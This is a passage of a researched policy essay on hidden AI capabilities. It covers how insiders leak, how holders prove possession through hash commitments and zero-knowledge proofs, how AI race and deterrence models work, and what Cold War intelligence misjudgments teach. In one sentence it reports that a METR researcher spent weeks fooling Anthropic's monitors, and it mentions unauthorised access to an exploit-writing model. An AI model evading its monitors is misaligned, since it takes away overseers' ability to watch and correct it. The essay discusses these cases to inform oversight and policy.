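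AISI and CAISI need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, and a Chinese company has little reason to give it. They can test open-weight models without permission, as CAISI has done with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but those tests don't show what the company's unreleased models can do.

The documented cases of hidden capability are therefore mostly American, and would be even if hidden holders were spread evenly around the world. Anthropic appears in them so often partly because it discloses more than it has to.

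### How far to trust insiders and leaks

California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. None of these protections allows an employee to reveal an unreleased model merely because it exists, so much of what the public hears comes from anonymous sources.

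Whether anyone talks depends heavily on how many people know. If each of 200 insiders independently had a 1 per cent chance of talking to a journalist in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 87 per cent. With 20 insiders it would be 18 per cent. A year without leaks is therefore some evidence against a secret model in general use at a large company, but very little against one known only to a small team. In an intelligence agency, where talking can mean prison, the chance per person is presumably far lower.

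A leak is more credible when its source is close to the facts. The draft announcement that leaked in March came from Anthropic itself, whereas the rumour about the Millennium problems had no traceable source and was wrong. Documents preserve details better than conversations do, but people can forge them.

An insider who has used an unreleased model is unlikely to be wrong about its existence, but comparing it with rivals is harder because few employees have used another company's internal models. The people who told Axios in November about far more powerful models at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about releasing them. That worry could have led them to overstate the models' strength, but probably not to invent the models.

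A second anonymous source often adds less than it seems to. Suppose a person in a position to know would report a secret model 40 per cent of the time if it existed, and 10 per cent of the time if it didn't, through some misunderstanding. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 4, and two independent reports have a ratio of 16. But if there is an even chance that both people are repeating the same conversation, the ratio for two reports is only

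(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4²) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1²) ≈ 5.1

Establishing that the two sources work in different departments and saw different things may therefore strengthen a journalist's evidence more than finding a third source would.

### Proving possession without publishing

A holder that wants secrecy now and credit later has a problem that scientists had long before computers. In 1610 Galileo saw that Saturn seemed to have a companion on each side, and he sent other astronomers an announcement with its letters scrambled. Robert Hooke did the same with his law of springs in 1676, publishing it as *ceiiinosssttuv*. Two years later he revealed the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Nobody could steal the result in the meantime, and Hooke could show that he had chosen those letters in 1676.

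However, an anagram only loosely commits its author to one message. Hooke's 14 letters can be arranged in about 1.2 billion ways. Nearly all are gibberish, but Johannes Kepler turned Galileo's letters into a message about two moons of Mars. A dishonest author could wait for somebody else's discovery and then look for an arrangement that fitted it.

A sealed note avoids this because it contains the whole text. Antoine Lavoisier deposited one with the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1772, recording that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and the academy opened it the following May. Everyone had to trust the academy to record the date correctly and keep the note shut. The NSA's claim to have had public-key cryptography before the British would be much easier to judge if the agency had left such a note with someone outside it.

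A hash commitment does the same job without an academy. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code or to find two documents that share one. The holder writes down the secret, adds a long random number and publishes the code for the two together. Without the random number, an outsider could hash likely guesses, such as the name of a famous conjecture with the word "proved", until one matched. Later the holder publishes the document and the number, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches.

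Anthropic did this in April 2026 for flaws that Mythos Preview had found and software makers had not yet fixed. Carlini and colleagues published the codes, and Anthropic promised to publish the details after the fixes. A match proves that somebody had written that exact text by the day the code appeared. It doesn't show how much earlier they had it, or whether they learned of the flaw from a model, a person or an outside tip.

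Someone could also abuse hash commitments by committing to a hundred different predictions and revealing only the one that came true. A commitment to a forecast or a vague claim is therefore worth little unless the author has to reveal what is behind every hash. The trick wouldn't work with software flaws, because a false description fails when someone tries it on the software.

Developers could use the same method to date a capability. Suppose a company publishes a hash of a model's parameters in March and gives an auditor the file in September. If the file's hash matches the published one, the model could already have done in March, with the same tools, whatever it can do in the auditor's tests. That sets a latest possible date for the model's ability. The public has never had such a date for Model 2. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published a hash of their computer-checked Euler proof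 on 22 August. It would have shown that they had the proof by that date, but not whether their drafts had influenced OpenAI's model.

To prove an ability rather than a single result, the holder has to solve problems it hasn't seen before. In 1535 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia solved 30 problems set by a rival, Antonio Maria Fior, without revealing his method. Most or all of them were cubic equations. Fior had a method from Scipione del Ferro, who had found it about 20 years earlier and never published it. The modern equivalent is a confidential demonstration in which a developer lets a tester such as AISI set new hacking tasks. If somebody without the capability had a 20 per cent chance of solving each task, the chance of solving ten in a row by luck would be about one in ten million. But unless the tester also watches the computers, it can't tell whether the answers came from the developer's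 model, a team of human experts or somebody else's model.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a tester with the secret. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. The standard illustration is a map that the holder claims to have coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match:

1. The holder swaps the three colours around at random and commits to each country's colour with a separate hash.
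2. The checker picks one border.
3. The holder opens the commitments for the two countries on either side, and the checker confirms that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

The checker sees two different colours in every round but learns nothing about the colouring, because the swap makes every pair equally likely. A holder without a valid colouring must have at least one bad border. If the map has 100 borders, each round has at least a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, so the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

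Mathematicians can translate any claim with an efficiently checkable proof into a colouring problem of this kind, so a holder could in principle prove that it had a computer-checked proof of a theorem, or an attack that works on a given program, without showing it. Doing this can take a great deal of computing, and would be especially hard for a proof of millions of lines. It also shows only that the holder has that particular secret. A holder that proves it has one working attack may have bought it and be unable to find another.

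| Method | What it proves about the date | What it proves about the content | What it proves about authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | The letters existed when the author sent them | Little, since other readings may fit | Who sent the letters |
| Sealed note | The text existed when the keeper received it | The exact text, once opened | Who deposited it |
| Hash commitment | The text existed when the code appeared | The exact text, once published | Nothing, unless the holder signed the code |
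| Confidential demonstration | The holder had the ability on the day of the test | Success on the tester's tasks | Little, unless the tester watches the work |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The holder had the secret when it made the proof | That a valid secret exists, without revealing it | Nothing about who found it |

### Why a lack is harder to prove

Some promises depend on knowing that nobody else has a capability. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a model that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and also has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic expects that it will often have too little information to tell.

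An organisation can prove that it has a capability with one successful demonstration, but to prove that it doesn't, it would have to show that none of its models can do the task on any computer it can use, with any setup its staff might try. A failed test covers only one model and one setup. The organisation also has a reason to fail on purpose, and even an honest one may not know what its model can do. OpenAI, for example, didn't know what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

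In arms control, for example, Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but did much of this in secret, without inspectors. More than a decade later, it still could not convince the United States that the weapons were gone.

Inspections of computing use could reveal some secret training runs. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training, and that developers should keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that each fingerprint belonged to a recorded run. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but only a 26 per cent chance if the run used 0.1 per cent.

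A clean result would be strong evidence that nobody had used those chips for a large secret run while the scheme was in force. It would not cover chips the inspectors didn't know about, older models, or stolen parameters running on a few servers. It also would not show what the declared models could do. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let a developer show, without handing over its records, that they contained no run above some limit, but the proofs could not show that the records were complete.

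Inspectors could also examine the research by interviewing staff and reading code, notes and experiment logs. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work, which would show an inspector which projects had people and computers. METR's researcher spent weeks fooling Anthropic's monitors, and only the notes would have revealed the plan, which suggests that such logs would need to be very broad. Even complete logs would be a poor guide to capabilities that nobody set out to build. For example, an inspector at Anthropic in early 2026 could have looked for a project to train Mythos Preview to hack and found none.

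## Acting while unsure who else has the capability

An organisation that reaches a new level of capability usually can't prove that others haven't, so it has to act while unsure. It can release the model, keep it in-house, warn the people whose software is at risk, or work towards the next level. Two opposite beliefs about hidden holders can make this choice look easier than it is.

### "Others probably have it already"

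One argument for releasing a model, or for racing to build a stronger one, runs as follows:

1. Other organisations probably have this capability already.
2. If others have it, one more holder makes little difference.
3. Therefore releasing the model or racing ahead does little harm.

The argument for release is strongest when a model with the capability is already free to download, as GLM-5.3 is for hacking. Releasing another equally capable model would give attackers very little they couldn't already get, and withholding it would mostly inconvenience defenders. Release may also make sense if the likely hidden holder is a hostile intelligence agency, since the agency's targets would at least get the tools it already has.

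The second premise is the weak point. It holds if "others" means everyone who might do harm, but the evidence usually shows only that someone has the capability. Suppose 50 equally harmful criminal groups would use a hacking model, and two of them already have one. A release would still give the capability to the other 48, doing 96 per cent of the damage it would have done if none of the groups had had it.

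The same reasoning can mislead a whole industry. Suppose ten companies have secretly reached a level, and each thinks its own release would add little because the other nine have the capability too. The first release would still spread the capability from ten companies to everybody.

The case for racing also assumes that rivals will reach the next level just as soon whatever the organisation does. That may be false, because rivals learn from published methods and speed up when they hear of progress elsewhere. The belief that others have already reached that level can also be wrong, as was the rumour that started OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

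### "Nobody else has it"

The opposite belief supports holding a model back:

1. No other organisation has the capability.
2. None will get it before defenders are ready.
3. Therefore there is time to hold the model back while they prepare.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview illustrates why even a short lead is useful. Project Glasswing's partners used the time to find and fix flaws while no other company was known to have a model that wrote exploits as well as Mythos Preview did. Once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't use it against anyone who has installed the fix.

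But the public evidence couldn't rule out a hidden holder, and outsiders got into Mythos Preview itself on the day of the announcement. The second premise is even weaker because it is a forecast. On some tests, Logan Graham's forecast of at least six months proved far too long.

Holding back can still be worthwhile when a second careful company has the same model. Suppose ten organisations are working towards a level, each takes 30 months on average, and each is equally likely to arrive on any given day, independently of the others. The first will arrive after three months on average. If only two of the ten would misuse the capability, the first of those two will arrive after 15 months on average. A company that stopped holding back as soon as any other organisation reached the level would therefore give up a year of protection on average. Theft could shorten the 15 months a great deal, so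 the estimate holds only if everyone who already has the model keeps it secure.

### Which decisions depend on which claim

| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Repair known flaws urgently | Whether anyone who would attack has the capability or will have it soon |
| Publish a model's weights | How many would-be attackers still lack the capability |
| Keep holding a model back | When the first would-be attacker is likely to get it anyway |
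| Speed up to match a rival | Whether that particular rival has it, and what coming second would cost |
| Claim to be first | Whether anyone at all had it earlier |

These decisions also call for different degrees of confidence. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that it is needed, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds its cost. If urgent repairs cost $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, they are worth making when the chance that an attacker has the capability is above 5 per cent. Suppose skipping a safety test adds $20 million of expected damage, and saves $25 million only if a rival has the same capability. Skipping the test makes sense only if the chance of that is above 80 per cent. An organisation that puts both chances at 30 per cent should make the repairs and run the test.

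### When knowing about rivals makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) found that better information about who has which capabilities can make an AI race more dangerous.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

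Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

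A team that knows only its own capability behaves differently. If it is strong it will probably win, so it can afford precautions, and only a weak team takes large risks. A team that doesn't know even its own capability can't tell whether it needs to. For two teams with maximum enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
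|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting and the race is safer. As μ rises, the danger fades more slowly if capabilities are public, because a close second is enough to make the leader reckless, whereas with private knowledge the danger arises only if both teams are weak. This result depends on the level of enmity, e. With e and μ both at 0.5, openness lowers the chance of disaster from 78 per cent, when each team knows only its own capability, to 67 per cent, when they know both.

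The assumption that the higher score always wins is unrealistic, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it for a race between two states. In their model,

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the usual mathematical constant, the lead is the difference between the two scores, and m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning, so cutting safety gains very little. When m is 6, the same lead gives a 65 per cent chance. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

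Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, this happens when m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because the benefit of showing a distant follower that it has little hope outweighs the harm of revealing a close race.

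Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. The Soviet satellite Sputnik revealed a close race in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

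Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. Both models also assume a fixed number of competitors, but an announcement can prompt new ones to join, which is one of its main effects.

### Why deterrence needs visible projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to see more of each other's projects. They expect rivals to sabotage any state on course to dominate others through AI, or to lose control of it, with methods from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none will dare try to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

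A state can't credibly threaten a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend transparency about data centres, surveillance of rival projects, and clear warnings about which actions would provoke which responses. A hidden holder weakens deterrence because it escapes the threat and gives other states a reason to suspect one another.

The disagreement with the race models is over what a state can do when it learns that a rival is close. In the models, it can only cut back on its own safety measures. If it can also threaten the rival's project, the same knowledge might slow both sides down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would have this effect but doubts that it could halt progress for good. It also warns of military escalation. If developers made their projects resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile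 attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

A visible AI project can invite an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Observers who can see a data centre still can't tell what the models inside can do, and they can't yet rule out hidden sites a tenth the size of the largest known one. Deterrence might therefore restrain the biggest training projects, but it would do little to stop a thief from running a stolen model on a few servers.

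### What a silent holder can learn from other silent holders

Several organisations may separately discover something that would be harmful to disclose, such as an easy way to remove a model's safeguards. Any one of them can make it public, whatever the others decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this makes disclosure too likely, even if every organisation means well.

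Suppose the true value of disclosure is −1, and each holder's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A holder discloses if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is 16 per cent. The chance that at least one of N holders discloses is

1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

With four holders this is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is about 82 per cent. The most optimistic holder decides for everyone, and the more holders there are, the more optimistic that holder is likely to be.

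A holder can correct for this by disclosing only if its estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 with two holders and 1 with four. If the true value were −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 for all four holders would cut the chance of disclosure from 50 to 9 per cent. But each holder has to know roughly how many others there are, because one that wrongly thinks it is alone will use a threshold of zero.

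A single holder achieves much less by holding back alone. If one of ten holders stays silent whatever it thinks and the others act as before, the chance of disclosure falls only from 82 to 79 per cent.

Other holders' silence can be evidence that disclosure is harmful. Suppose disclosure is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, with the same errors as before, so a holder judges correctly 84 per cent of the time. A holder that favours it should be 84 per cent confident that disclosure would do good. If the holder then learns that two others independently considered the question and decided against disclosure, its confidence should fall to 16 per cent.

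That inference holds only if the others have the capability, know they have it, have had time to decide, are free to speak and are weighing the public good. If each of the other organisations has only a 20 per cent chance of having the capability, one organisation's silence is very weak evidence that disclosure would harm the public, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Ten such silences, if independent, would lower the first holder's confidence from 84 to about 54 per cent. Silence from a company protecting its lead, or from an agency that never discloses anything, is not evidence about whether disclosure would harm the public.

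Bostrom and colleagues give a case from nuclear physics. In early 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, and some of them may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British bomb project, but that probably gives him too much credit, since other scientists had already alerted the British government after reading the Paris team's paper.

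Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a holder should imagine a vote among everyone able to disclose, and go along with the likely majority. An obvious counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access presumably opposed a leak, so the rule would have kept him quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, and that people may more readily remember the unilateral acts that turned out well. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that the historical record favors unilateral action. The case for restraint is strongest when disclosure can't be undone, as with publishing a model's weights. It is much weaker for a private warning to the maker of vulnerable software, who can fix the flaw without telling attackers about it.

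### September 1949: the rival already had the bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb. On 20 September the CIA's Office of Research and Estimates still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Burr's (2009) edited collection of declassified documents on the test.

In its first estimate, in October 1946, the office had expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. The most probable date was nearly four years too late, and even the earliest possible date was late by about ten months.

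The analysts relied heavily on a supposed shortage of uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and Western governments had bought up supplies elsewhere. But in early 1947 a source at a German chemical works reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. That much pure calcium had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and it would have been enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts trusted the surveys instead, and they had no direct evidence of the ore that Soviet miners were extracting in the Urals. An observer who rules out an AI developer because it has too few known chips could make the same mistake.

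The United States detected the Soviet atomic test quickly because it had prepared for one, even though its analysts thought a test was years away. In 1947 General Eisenhower assigned the Army Air Forces to detect foreign atomic explosions, and by spring 1949 an interim detection network was operating routinely. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles, which triggered the network's 112th alert. Natural events had caused the previous 111. By the time President Truman announced the test on 23 September, leading scientists had endorsed the conclusion that the Soviets had exploded a bomb.

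The Soviet government had wanted secrecy so that the United States would have no reason to speed up its own weapons work. After Truman spoke, it still didn't admit to a test, and tried to suggest that it had had the bomb since 1947. The discovery helped prompt an American policy paper in April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. The mistaken forecast did less damage than it might have, because the detection flights revealed the error within weeks.

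### The missile gap: the rival had almost nothing

A few years later, American analysts made the opposite mistake. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, and in February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that mass production was under way. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the US intelligence estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis established:

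| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force estimate | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the United States had at least as many ICBMs deployed as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed missile gap.

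American analysts knew that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, and reasonably but wrongly assumed that they would deploy it widely. The missile was too cumbersome, and the Soviets were waiting for a smaller one. In spring 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Air Force officers replied that American intelligence must be missing the rest, since spy planes had not covered much of the country. But CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and it was hard to explain why there was no sign of them. Still, in August 1960 the CIA's director favoured a forecast of 400 launchers by mid-1963, and the Air Force raised its own forecast to 700.

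Parkinson and Potter say that the controversy led directly to the U-2 flight of 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down the plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead for a rapid and risky American build-up, which had produced 40 missiles by 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. That belief can't explain the whole build-up, because most of the missiles came after the intelligence agencies had corrected it.

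US intelligence corrected its estimate when it got better evidence. Satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. The new estimate of 21 September 1961 (Office of the Historian, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, 1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the actual figure of 91. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.
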